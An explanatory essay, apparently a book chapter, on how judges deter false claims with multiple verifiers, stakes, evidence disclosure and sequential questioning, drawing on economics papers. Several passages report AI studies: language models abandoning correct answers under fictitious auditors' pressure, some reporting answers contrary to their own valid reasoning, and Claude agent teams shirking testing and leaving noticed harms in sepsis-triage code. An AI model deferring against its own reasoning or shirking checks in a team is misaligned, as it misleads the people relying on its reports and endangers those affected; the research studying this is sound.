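Suppose that each of *k* verifiers independently has a chance *q* of holding evidence against a lie, and that any verifier with evidence reveals it. The chance that none of them has evidence is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

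The courier that kept a £400 phone and could lose only a £100 deposit had a deterrence threshold of 80%. If several neighbours own cameras, and each camera has a 20% chance of having recorded the doorstep, the figures are as follows:

| Cameras | Chance that at least one recorded the doorstep | Penalty needed to deter the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £1,600 |
| 2 | 36% | £711 |
| 4 | 59% | £278 |
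| 8 | 83% | £81 |
| 16 | 97% | £12 |

The £100 deposit is large enough with eight cameras but falls just short with seven. Each new camera raises the chance of exposure by less than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points, the eighth about 4 and the sixteenth less than 1. If *q* is zero, as when only the courier could refute its own claim, extra verifiers don't raise the chance of exposure.

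### When verifiers share a blind spot

The formula assumes that the cameras fail independently. Suppose instead that they work only in daylight, that half of all deliveries happen in daylight, and that each camera then has a 40% chance of recording the doorstep. Each camera still records 20% of deliveries overall, but the chance that at least one does is now ½ × (1 − 0.6^*k*). This chance is 32% with two cameras, 44% with four and 49% with eight, and it never passes 50%. The platform would need a penalty of more than £400 however many cameras there were.

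The courier also knows whether it is dark. Four cameras have an 87% chance of catching a theft in daylight, which is enough to deter it, but no number of cameras deters a theft at night. When verifiers fail together and the claimant can tell when this will happen, the average chance of exposure does not reliably predict deterrence.

Verifiers can also lose their independence by hearing each other's verdicts. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave language models problems to solve and told them that other models, described as auditors, supported a wrong answer. The auditors were only names in the prompt. When the prompt named two, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems, from 100% to 23% on another and from 98% to 9% on a third. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not swayed. In one set of runs, 68% of the models'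 reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were correct, so some models worked out the right answer and then reported the wrong one.

Auditors from the same family as the model did more damage than a mixed group. To benefit from several verifiers, a judge should therefore choose ones that differ from each other and collect each verifier's report before that verifier sees any others.

### Why each verifier checks less

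So far, verifiers have held evidence by luck. If they have to pay for each check, their number also affects how often they look.

Mamageishvili and Felten extend their one-verifier game to *n* verifiers. They assume that all the verifiers check with the same probability, *α*, and decide at the same time. Verifiers that find a false claim split the claimant's stake, *R*, equally. If nobody checks, the claimant gains *U* and each verifier loses its own stake, *L*.

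As in the game with one verifier, the claimant's expected loss from a lie must equal its expected gain:

(1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) × *R* = (1 − *α*)^*n* × *U*.

The chance that nobody checks, (1 − *α*)^*n*, is therefore *R*/(*R* + *U*), and the chance that at least one verifier checks is *U*/(*R* + *U*). Neither depends on *n*, so both are the same as with a single verifier. If a larger group caught a larger share of lies, the claimant would stop lying, and then nobody would have a reason to check.

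A verifier will mix only if its expected reward covers the cost of a check, *C*. When a claim is false, the verifiers together collect *R* × *U*/(*R* + *U*) on average. An average of *nα* of them check, so each one that does can expect

*RU*/((*R* + *U*) × *nα*).

This, multiplied by the probability that the claim is false, must equal about *C*. (The full formula adds the verifiers' own losses from a missed lie, which are small here unless the judge fines verifiers for lies that others catch.) As *n* grows, more verifiers share each reward, so checking is worthwhile only if claims are false more often.

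With the values used earlier, $1 for a check, $1 million for the claimant's stake, $100,000 for each verifier's stake and $1 billion to steal, the formulas give:

| Verifiers | Claims each one checks | Average checks per claim | False claims per million | Undetected lies per billion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68.4% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
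| 12 | 43.8% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Together, twelve verifiers do about five times as much checking as one, yet about six times as many lies get through. The average loss from theft rises from 91 cents per claim to about $5.25. The damage levels off, though, and even with thousands of verifiers the claimant would lie in only about 6.9 claims per million.

Mamageishvili and Felten give a failure probability of 3.445 in a million for twelve verifiers, which appears to be mistakenly high. Their figure equals the rate of lying, 3.448 in a million, multiplied by the 99.9% chance that somebody checks. But a failure requires that nobody checks, which has a 0.1% chance, so the correct probability is about 3.4 in a billion.

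Mamageishvili and Felten's rate of 3.4 false claims in a million is lower than the 5.3 in the table because they assume a harsher rule, under which a verifier that misses a lie loses its whole stake even if another verifier catches it. A judge can use this rule only when there are several verifiers, because when one catches a lie, the judge learns that the others missed it. The fine reduces the dilution but does not remove it, and they conclude that a system should have as few verifiers as possible.

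### Leaving the work to one verifier

*Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2024) studies a similar game. There is always an equilibrium in which every verifier sometimes checks, but there may be others in which some verifiers share the checking and the rest never check. Among the symmetric equilibria for a pool of fixed size, the average loss is smallest when the fewest verifiers share the checking.

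In an extreme case under Mamageishvili and Felten's values, one verifier checks 99.9% of claims and the other eleven do nothing. An idle verifier that started checking would usually have to split the reward and would earn less than 50 cents per check, which costs $1, so it stays idle. The claimant then lies as rarely as it would with a single verifier. A judge might bring about this arrangement by publicly naming one verifier as responsible.

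Liu and Zeng nevertheless recommend a large pool of verifiers. In their model, the verifiers share a fixed payment whenever a claim stands, even if it is false and nobody has noticed. With more verifiers, each gets a smaller share and so loses less by exposing a lie. Whether a larger pool helps therefore depends partly on what the judge pays verifiers when a claim stands.

### Spare verifiers and outsiders

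A lone verifier is also a single point of failure. Suppose it is offline 1% of the time, and the claimant knows this but cannot tell when. Even if the verifier checks every claim while it is online, it catches only 99% of lies, below the 99.9% needed to deter the claimant. The claimant would lie every time, for an average gain of 0.01 × $1 billion − 0.99 × $1 million, or about $9 million per lie.

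Adding a second verifier whose outages are independent of the first's raises the highest possible detection rate to 99.99%, which makes deterrence possible again. But if both verifiers rent computers from the same company, they may go offline together.

Larger pools are less vulnerable to unexpected failures. If a pool has only one verifier and it goes offline, every lie succeeds. If two of the twelve verifiers go offline without anyone noticing, the chance that nobody checks a claim rises from 0.10% to 0.32%, and undetected lies rise from about 5 to about 17 per billion claims.

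Spare verifiers may also come from outside the pool. Mamageishvili and Felten call outsiders without a stake *silent* verifiers, and these can win more when the pool is larger. With twelve staked verifiers, an outsider's successful challenge earns all their stakes and the claimant's, or $2.2 million. But if the staked verifiers behave as in the table, only about five lies in a billion get past them, so an outsider would earn an average of about one cent per check, and each check costs $1.

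Mamageishvili and Felten find that outsiders can become active in larger groups. But their formula multiplies the outsider's prize by the chance that a staked verifier has found the lie, when it should use the chance that all of them have missed it. With the corrected formula, a group of twelve staked verifiers and one outsider has two equilibria of interest. In one, the outsider never checks. In the other, the outsider checks about 99.7% of claims, each staked verifier checks only about 10%, and the claimant lies in about 1.6 claims per million instead of 5.3. The large prize reduces lying, but deterrence then depends mostly on an outsider who never agreed to check.

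An outsider that has already worked out the result for its own purposes is more dependable, because a challenge costs it almost nothing.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The problem of leaving burdensome work to others predates blockchains. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a group in which everyone benefits if at least one member takes on the burden of acting. He connected this to the *diffusion of responsibility* that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, when they found that people were less likely to report an emergency if they thought others were present.

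Let the benefit be *b* and the cost *c*. A volunteer gets *b* − *c* for certain. Somebody who holds back gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 members acts, and otherwise nothing. If each member acts with probability *p*, the two options are equally good when

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*.

In a larger group, each member acts less often, and even the chance that anyone acts falls. If acting uses up half of the benefit, somebody acts 65% of the time in a group of three, but only 52% of the time in a group of fifteen. In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, the chance that anyone checks stays the same as the group grows, because the claimant lies more often when the verifiers have less reason to check, whereas an emergency does not depend on the number of bystanders.

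Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested these predictions with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each made a single decision. The benefit was €10. When volunteering cost €5, the results were:

| Group size | Members predicted to volunteer | Members who volunteered | Groups predicted to have a volunteer | Groups that had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
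| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| About 100 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 100% |

People in the larger groups volunteered far more often than the theory predicts, and every one of those groups had a volunteer as a result. A cost of €8 clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three, where the share of groups with a volunteer fell to 41%. The evidence on large groups is limited because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

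Practice does not seem to make people behave as the theory predicts either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2017) in which groups of 2 to 12 played 20 times. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but those groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. For the judge, this means a large pool of verifiers may check more claims than the theory suggests, but with duplicated work. In the group of about 100, roughly one person in five volunteered when one volunteer would have been enough.

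However, these volunteers knew that their group needed someone to act, whereas a verifier has to spend resources on checking before it knows whether there is a lie to find.

### Quick checks and long searches

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who choose how much effort to spend on finding out a fact. The search can fail, and anyone who succeeds tells everyone they are connected to. More connections give each voter more people to learn from, but also more reason to leave the search to them.

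The two effects cancel exactly if each extra hour of searching is always equally likely to turn up the answer. Suppose each person finds it at an average rate of once every two hours, an hour of effort costs £1 and the answer is worth £20 to each of them. Ginzburg's formula gives a 10% chance that nobody finds the answer, whether one person searches or ten connected people do. The total search time is about 4.6 hours either way, and ten people divide it between them.

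More connections leave voters better informed if most of the progress comes in the first few minutes of a search, because many short searches then work better than one long one. If progress comes only after long study, voters know less because dividing the effort wastes it. Ginzburg's examples are how a politician voted, which is easy to look up, and whether the politician is corrupt, which is hard to find out. A judge might likewise expect a crowd to catch a false delivery report that anyone can disprove by looking at the doorstep, but not a fraud that takes weeks to investigate.

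Ginzburg also finds that fewer voters learn the truth when their preferences become more extreme, because learning it is less likely to change how they vote. The facts in this model are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover how claimants might respond if they know that hard claims receive less scrutiny.

### Checking in company

People may check less in a group even without calculating what others will do. Jun, Meng and Johar (2017), in *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking*, ran eight experiments on how people evaluate doubtful claims. In one, participants judged each of 36 news headlines true or false, or flagged it for checking. Half saw only their own username on the screen. The other half also saw the names of 102 other people who were supposedly logged on, and they flagged fewer headlines. Columbia Business School reports an average reduction of 35% across the experiments.

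Even with a reduction of this size, two people can be more likely than one to flag a false headline. If one person alone has a 20% chance of flagging it, each of two people in company has a 13% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 24%. Two people would do worse than one only if a person alone would flag more than about 71% of false headlines.

The researchers considered whether participants were relying on others to check, following a social norm of taking people at their word, or feeling safer in a crowd and lowering their guard. The evidence mostly supported the last explanation. Among participants in a group, those who had first done exercises to make them more vigilant flagged nearly twice as many headlines as those who had not. If lowered vigilance is the cause, paying people more for each error they find may not fully solve the problem,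 because they first have to suspect an error.

AI agents can show a similar pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but meeting both targets was impossible. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

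No agent had any reason to deceive the others, but most of the teams' programs missed more cases than those written by single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part without testing the whole program, and they were less likely to fix the problems they noticed. Across the models, the estimated gap was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

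Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility for safety and the authority to change any part of the program helped more, especially if the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and these behaviours explained less of it.

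Models differ in how they respond to larger groups. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) measures how often agents seek out costly information. One model still sought it 96% of the time in groups of ten. Muse Spark 1.1 sought it 48% of the time in pairs, and it obtained and passed on valid information less often as the group grew. A judge therefore can't count on a verifier to be as diligent in a large group as it is alone or in a pair.

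### Who can check whom

In the models so far, any verifier can check any claim. In practice, an agent may know about some claimants and not others, so the judge has to consider which claims each verifier can check, as well as how many verifiers there are.

*Self-Ratings and Peer Review* (Baumann, 2018) studies a judge who wants to give a prize, such as a promotion, to the best candidate. Every candidate wants the prize and knows its own quality and that of its neighbours in a network, for example the colleagues it has worked with. Each candidate sends the judge an application about itself and a reference about each neighbour. There are no payments or fines, but candidates must support their statements with some evidence, which limits how far those statements can be from the truth.

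Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and nobody can misstate it by more than 20 points. If the highest quality claimed in an application is below 100, the judge picks the candidate who claimed it. If one or more candidates claim 100, the judge picks the one among them whose lowest reference is highest.

Suppose three candidates all know each other and have true scores of 95, 90 and 60. The top two both claim 100, and the third can claim at most 80. Nobody can give the best candidate a reference below 75, but the best candidate can mark its closest rival down to 70, so the best candidate wins. Baumann proves that this happens in every equilibrium if the network is complete (everyone knows everyone else).

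The judge needs both applications and references. Applications alone would leave the top two candidates tied at 100, and references alone would fail if all the candidates scored below 20, because their rivals could mark them all down to 0.

The references do not stop candidates from exaggerating. The judge still finds the best candidate because everybody can exaggerate by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A judge who can predict how agents will lie can therefore sometimes make a good decision without deterring the lies.

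The rule can fail when a link is missing. Suppose Ann scores 95, Ben 40 and Cat 85, and Ben knows both women but they don't know each other. Ann and Cat both claim 100, so Ben's references decide the result. Ben can claim at most 60, so he can't win and what he writes makes no difference to him. He may mark both rivals down by 20, in which case Ann wins, or he may just as well give Ann 85 and Cat 95, in which case Cat wins. Ann has the strongest reason to expose the false reference about Cat, but she can't because she knows nothing about her.

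Baumann shows that a small preference for honesty can solve this problem. If candidates lie only when it improves their own chances, Ben tells the truth. Candidates with this preference require a slightly different rule, under which a winner normally has to contradict a neighbour or claim to be far better than every neighbour. This rule works in a complete network and in a star, where one candidate knows everyone and the others know only that candidate. It also works in a windmill, where one candidate still knows everyone but the others form separate groups whose members all know each other.

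Adding links to a star can make the result worse, because the extra links give candidates more to report but can also give them a reason to lie. With five candidates, a star has four links and a complete network has ten, and the rule works in both. Baumann finds that it can fail with eight links, when one candidate knows all the others and each of the other four knows all but one of the rest. Suppose all five are strong. Two middle-ranked candidates may then give the best candidate and a weaker one equally low references, so the judge has to choose between those two at random. The two liars each do this because they would share the prize if the one candidate they don't know turned out to be the best.

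Real referees have other motives too. According to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of research on systems in which people evaluate each other, employees give colleagues lower marks when they are competing for promotion, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favour friends and family in their reports. Baumann's model fits the lower marks but not the favouritism. If Ben is Cat's friend, he has a reason to swap the two references, even if he would never lie to help himself.

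The survey also finds that people often make mistakes when they evaluate their peers. Baumann's rule is sensitive to these mistakes because it relies on each candidate's worst reference. In the example with complete information, the best candidate would lose the prize because of a single mistaken reference of 65, however many accurate references the judge received.

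## What if nobody knows who holds the evidence?

Baumann's candidates know whose claims they can check, but often nobody knows who holds the evidence. A courier may not know which doorsteps have cameras, a camera's owner may not know whether a neighbour also has footage, and the platform may not know whether any footage exists. This uncertainty can help or hurt deterrence, depending on who lacks the information.

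### A claimant that doesn't know who could refute it

Suppose a courier gains £4 by falsely reporting a delivery. One doorstep in five has a camera, and its owner always exposes a lie. The courier's behaviour depends on what it knows about the cameras:

| Fine | Deterrence threshold | Courier knows where the cameras are | Courier knows only how common they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 50% | lies at four doorsteps in five | lies everywhere |
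| £36 | 10% | lies at four doorsteps in five | never lies |

If the camera positions are secret, a lie at any doorstep has a 20% chance of being exposed. That deters every lie if the fine is above £16 and none if it is lower. A platform that can impose only a £4 fine should therefore reveal some information about the positions, but not all of it. It could publish a list of just under 40% of doorsteps that includes all those with cameras. A lie at a listed doorstep would then have just over a 50% chance of being exposed, so the courier would be honest at nearly twice as many doorsteps as if it knew the exact positions.

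When inspectors move around, the claimant can also learn from their past visits. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment on illegal sales of hake in which the frequency and predictability of inspectors' visits varied between markets. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination. Frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule.

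The inspectors themselves can be visible. In the game that *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) analyses, an attacker who can watch the patrols is no harder to catch than one who can't, as long as the defender randomises the timing in the right way. Visible checks may even deter more. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, gives the standard theoretical explanation that passengers who see uniformed inspectors expect a higher chance of being caught. A judge can announce that checks happen and still keep their times and places unpredictable.

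### Verifiers that don't know what others hold

A verifier that thinks others may have the same evidence could leave them to show it, or could decide that hiding its own is pointless. Which it does depends on whether showing or hiding the evidence has a downside for the verifier.

In the building project example, a study puts the threat to nature at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the government will assume 50 if it hears nothing. If only the environmental organisation has the study, publishing it raises the government's estimate by 10 points. The organisation considers publishing worthwhile only if it raises the estimate by at least 8 points, so it publishes. But if there is a 30% chance that somebody else will reveal the same finding, publishing raises the estimate by only 7 points on average, so the organisation stays silent.

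Now suppose only the firm has the study, and hiding it costs the firm the equivalent of 8 points. The firm hides it, because doing so keeps the estimate 10 points lower. But if there is a 30% chance that the finding will come out anyway, hiding it lowers the estimate by only 7 points on average, so the firm discloses it.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds this pattern more generally. Adding senders of information makes each one less willing to disclose if disclosure is costly, and more willing if concealment is costly. In the first case, the judge can be worse off with more senders, even if they want opposite things. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), by the same economists, traces the effect to the fact that, roughly, people who disagree each expect new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view.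 The organisation therefore expects others' evidence to bring the judge closer to its view, and the firm expects others' evidence to undo its concealment.

Searching for evidence is different from disclosing it. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), Kartik, Lee and Suen find that an expert searches less when other experts search more. Forcing experts to publish everything they find may not make them search more. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that an agent who must reveal all its evidence has no reason to look for any, because on average the evidence would leave the judge's belief where it started. Giving experts more freedom to hide bad results can therefore lead them to search more and, in the end, disclose more.

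### How a strong firm can look average

Liars mostly benefit when the judge doesn't know who holds evidence. When agents only sometimes have evidence, one that hides it can pass for one that has none, like the silent sellers in Dye's model. Banerjee and Chen study this problem in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*. Their agents know the state, but each agent's evidence is random and known only to that agent. Everyone, including the judge, knows the probabilities.

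In an early version of the paper, a government is awarding a grant to develop a vaccine. Everyone knows that firm B's research is of medium quality. The firms also know the quality of firm A's research, but the government does not. Each firm wants the grant whatever the truth is. Firm A's only useful evidence is a good candidate vaccine, one with only minor side effects:

| Quality of firm A | Chance that it has a good candidate | Firm the government wants to fund |
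|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | A |
| Medium | 40% | B |
| Low | 0% | B |

A good candidate proves that firm A's quality is not low, but doesn't show whether it is medium or high. The odds differ between those two states, so one might hope the government could use them.

A high-quality firm can make itself indistinguishable from an honest medium-quality firm by showing its good candidate only two times in three when it has one. It then shows a candidate 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%, of the time, exactly as often as the medium-quality firm does. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*, meaning false reporting that exactly reproduces the pattern of claims and evidence another state would produce.

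A high-quality firm wants the grant but may be unable to avoid being treated as a medium-quality one. Suppose firm A's quality is high, but both firms act as they would if it were medium, so the grant goes to firm B. Firm A would like to object, but a medium-quality firm with a good candidate could say the same things and show the same evidence. If the objection won firm A the grant or a payment, a medium-quality firm would make it too, and the rules would fail for medium-quality firms. A judge whose rules work for medium-quality firms must therefore not reward the objection, so the wrong decision is an equilibrium when firm A's quality is high. The plan therefore fails, because Banerjee and Chen want every equilibrium to give the right outcome.

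Banerjee and Chen's condition, *No Perfect Deceptions*, concerns false claims that nobody's evidence can refute. When every agent can reproduce the pattern of evidence that would exist if the claim were true, the judge's plan must assign the same outcome to the true state and the claimed one. They prove that a judge who can use payments can carry out a plan if and only if the plan meets this condition. The argument about firm A's objection is the core of the proof that the condition is necessary. It holds for any payments the judge might threaten, provided nobody pays in equilibrium.

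Agents can hide evidence but can't invent it, so a firm can look worse than it is but not better. A high-quality firm can look medium, but a medium-quality firm can't look high, because it would have to show a good candidate 60% of the time. A medium-quality firm can look low by hiding every candidate, but this doesn't violate the condition, because 40% of the time the firm has a candidate that refutes "low".

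### A small chance of proof

The government can carry out its plan if high-quality firms instead have a 10% chance of having conclusive proof of their quality, a 50% chance of having only a good candidate and a 40% chance of having neither. A high-quality firm can still imitate a medium-quality one, but 10% of the time it has an objection that no medium-quality firm could make, which the judge can safely reward.

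A judge could also block a perfect deception by finding another verifier whose evidence would be more common if the false claim were true. Suppose an inspector who knows firm A's quality finds a documented fault in 30% of medium-quality firms and 10% of high-quality ones. A fault alone doesn't prove that the firm is medium-quality. But when firm A's quality is high, the inspector can't produce faults 30% of the time, so the agents can't imitate the medium state perfectly.

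### Betting on evidence

If firm A is of medium quality and both firms say it is high, nothing they could show would refute the claim. Even a high-quality firm has no good candidate 40% of the time. The judge can still expose the lie by letting firm B bet on firm A's evidence. Firm B wins £1 if firm A shows no good candidate and loses £1 if it does:

| True quality of firm A | What firm A does | Chance that it shows a good candidate | Firm B's average gain |
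|---|---|---|---|
| High | shows everything | 60% | −20p |
| Medium | shows everything | 40% | +20p |
| Medium | hides half of its good candidates | 20% | +60p |

Firm B gains from the bet only if the claim is false, and hiding evidence leaves firm A worse off. No such bet exists against a perfect deception, because any bet that loses money against an honest medium-quality firm also loses money against a high-quality firm that imitates one.

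The bet triggers small rewards for showing evidence, so firm A shows all it has. The judge doesn't use the result of the bet to decide firm A's quality, because that result could be down to luck. The latest revision then uses *competing scoring rules*. Firm B predicts firm A's pattern of evidence and earns money if its prediction fits the evidence better than firm A's own claim does. When firm A shows everything, the truth fits best on average, so firm B predicts the medium pattern. A change of outcome is again worth at most 1, and firm A must pay slightly more than that if its claim differs from firm B's prediction, so it is better off telling the truth. If both firms are honest, their scores cancel out, and betting would cost firm B more on average than the rewards it triggers, so nobody pays anything.

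Refutations that happen rarely need a further device, because a fine alone would have to be very large to deter the lie. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by asking each agent to forecast how likely another agent is to refute the claim they have agreed on. Suppose both firms say "medium" when firm A's quality is high:

1. In the one case in ten where firm A has conclusive proof, it shows it for a small reward.
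2. Firm B knows this and, because the judge pays for accurate forecasts, forecasts a 10% chance of refutation.
3. Any forecast above zero triggers small rewards for all of firm A's evidence, even when it has no conclusive proof. Firm A therefore always shows everything.
4. The evidence now follows the high-quality pattern of 10%, 50% and 40%. Firm B scores better on average by predicting that pattern, and firm A has to abandon its claim of "medium" to avoid the payment for disagreement.

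No payment needs to be much above 1, no matter how rare the proof is. By comparison, the refutation payment was 5 in the two-agent rules for agents that know each other's evidence.

These small payments depend on the judge knowing the odds. If high-quality firms really had a good candidate only 45% of the time, firm B would gain 10p on average by betting against an honest firm. The bets also assume that an agent who knows the state can't learn anything more about the others' evidence from its own. Banerjee and Chen acknowledge that the full procedure is too complicated to be practical. Their latest revision relaxes the assumption that every agent knows the state. Under a more general version of the condition, the judge can still get the right outcome if the group is large enough and what the other agents know almost determines what each agent knows.

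### Asking verifiers in turn

A judge that has to persuade agents to gather evidence can ask them all at once or one at a time, and can tell them what has happened so far or keep it secret. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies agents that compete for a prize by proving their own value to the judge, not by checking each other. The judge can't use payments. If the agents are alike, the best rule is to ask them in random order and give the prize to the first one whose value is above a threshold. If no agent's value is above the threshold, the one with the highest value wins.

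With two agents and a threshold that each has an even chance of passing, an agent that gathers evidence wins with these probabilities:

| How the judge asks | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Both at once, with the prize going to the higher value | 50% |
| In turn, and the agent knows it is first | 62.5% |
| In turn, and the agent knows it is second | 75% |
| In turn, and the agent doesn't know its position | 66.7% |

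If gathering evidence costs 65% of the prize's value, an agent that knows it is first will refuse, but one that doesn't know its position will agree. That agent agrees because gathering evidence has to be worthwhile only on average across its possible positions, not in every one. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that agents may be able to guess their position from how long the process has been running.

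The same reasoning applies to verifiers, although for them the second position is less attractive. Suppose one claim in ten is false, a check costs £1 and finds half of all lies, and the first verifier to refute a claim earns £30. The first verifier has a 5% chance of finding a lie, worth £1.50 on average. If the second knows that the first found nothing, its chance is only 2.6%, worth 79p, so it won't check. If neither knows its position, the average chance is 3.8%, worth £1.15, so both will check when asked and together catch 75% of lies instead of 50%.

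Secrecy also works for agents that all want the same decision. *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) finds that the best scheme is to ask them for reports in random order, without telling them their position or what others reported.

It sometimes helps an agent to know that earlier answers have made its own decisive. If three agents decide by majority, the third one's answer matters only if the first two disagree. *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2012) shows that an agent may then be willing to do a calculation that takes effort, which it would have skipped if the judge had asked everyone at once. The judge in that model reveals all the answers, but it may not need to. If it asks the third agent only when the first two disagree, the agent can infer from the request that its answer matters.

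Agents who can't see the other answers can still guess what the judge wants to hear. In Shen (2025), *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, a client with private information consults several experts and hires one to carry out the recommendation that expert made. The client again does best by asking them in turn without revealing what came before. But if the experts think the client trusts its own information too much, they may recommend what they expect it to believe already. Consulting more experts can solve this.

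### Showing the claimant the judge's own evidence

*Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2019) shows that a judge who can't use payments often gains nothing by keeping the evidence it already has about a claim secret in order to catch liars.

In their example, half of all defendants are guilty, and a preliminary investigation is right two-thirds of the time. A trial always reveals the truth but is expensive. The judge wants to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. If defendants know the investigation's result and the judge, regardless of that result, acquits half of those who admit guilt, the judge must try half of those who plead innocent, or one defendant in four.

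If the findings are secret, the judge can limit trials to three-quarters of the defendants who plead innocent but whose investigation points to guilt. A guilty defendant who pleads innocent then has a 2/3 × 3/4, or 50%, chance of a trial, so lying is no better than confessing. Only one defendant in eight now goes to trial.

The judge can do equally well without the secrecy that seems to have halved the number of trials, by changing which guilty defendants go free. The judge acquits a quarter of those who confess when the investigation points to guilt, and everyone who confesses when it points to innocence. Half of the guilty still go free overall, and a defendant who has seen the findings gains nothing by lying.

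Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that a judge using the best rule loses nothing by revealing the investigation's findings. Under that rule, the judge acquits if the findings suggest innocence strongly enough, and otherwise convicts unless the defendant asks for a trial. Secrecy can help if the judge can use payments, because the judge can then ask defendants to bet on the hidden findings, and guilty and innocent defendants will bet differently. It can also help if a finding that favours the defendant directly makes acquittal worse for the judge.

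### When to ask for more evidence

A judge can make silence more informative by asking for evidence at a particular time. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses the example of liver transplants in the United States, where sicker patients get higher priority. Transplant centres must update the test results of the most critical patients every seven days and those of others every one, three or twelve months, but they may report new results earlier. According to records, centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and wait until the deadline to report those that lower it.

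In the model, the judge decides after two periods, and the patient's condition may change between them. A centre can pay for a test in either period, but it sometimes learns the patient's condition without one, for example after a medical emergency. The judge can deny priority if the centre fails to provide a test the judge asked for. If the judge didn't ask for one, it can't tell whether the centre has no result or is hiding one.

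If testing costs are moderate and the judge ignores the centre's incentives, the judge will ask for a test in the second period only if it received no result in the first. A centre may exploit this by testing early on its own initiative and reporting the result only if it raises the patient's priority. Reporting early also lets the centre avoid the second test, which might have shown that the patient had improved.

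When this trick would benefit a centre, the judge's best policy is to ask for a second test after a report that favours the patient or no report, but not after an unfavourable one. An early favourable result is then not enough to secure a liver. The judge pays for more tests than it would if centres reported everything, but Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that this is the least testing that will induce full disclosure if the judge always makes the best decision on the evidence it has. If tests are cheap for both sides, this bias is unnecessary. If they are expensive for both, the judge does best to request none and rely less on the centre's reports when making decisions.

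## What if the verifiers guess, lie or collude?

Rewards for refuting lies can tempt verifiers to cheat too. A verifier may challenge a claim without checking it, report something it did not see, or accept the claimant's money to keep quiet.

### Challenging without looking

Suppose the delivery platform again pays a neighbour £20 for exposing a false delivery report, and one report in ten is false. If challenges are free, a neighbour who challenges every report without checking earns £2 per report on average. Walking over to check takes effort worth 50p, so a neighbour who checks first earns only £1.50. Neighbours therefore do better by challenging every report, and the platform has to investigate every delivery.

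The platform can instead make the challenger put down a stake, *D*, and lose it if the report is true. A blind challenge now earns 0.1 × £20 − 0.9 × *D* on average. Checking first still earns £1.50, because a neighbour who has checked a report challenges it only if it is false. Checking earns more than guessing once the stake is above 56p, and guessing loses money once it is above £2.22.

Honest challengers risk the same stake, *D*, and can't always be certain that a report is false. A neighbour who sees an empty doorstep can't rule out that the recipient has already taken the parcel in. If the neighbour thinks the report is false with probability *q*, a challenge is worth *q* × £20 − (1 − *q*) × *D* on average, which is positive only if *q* is above *D*/(*D* + £20).

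| Challenger's stake | Average gain from a blind challenge | How sure an honest challenger must be |
|---|---|---|
| none | £2.00 | 0% |
| £1 | £1.10 | 5% |
| £5 | −£2.50 | 20% |
| £20 | −£16.00 | 50% |
| £80 | −£70.00 | 80% |

A neighbour who is 75% sure will challenge if the stake is £20 but not if it is £80. A stake also shuts out anyone who can't afford it, however sure they are. The platform therefore has good reason to set the stake only a little above the level that makes guessing worse than checking.

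*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) studies blind challenges on blockchains, where a verifier disputes a claim without checking it. The claimant and the challenger each stake *s*, and a successful challenger receives half of the claimant's stake. In the main example, a check costs *s*/24 and an undetected lie gains the claimant 24*s*. Landis describes an outcome in which the claimant is honest only 70% of the time, and the verifier leaves one claim in five unchecked and challenges most of those anyway.

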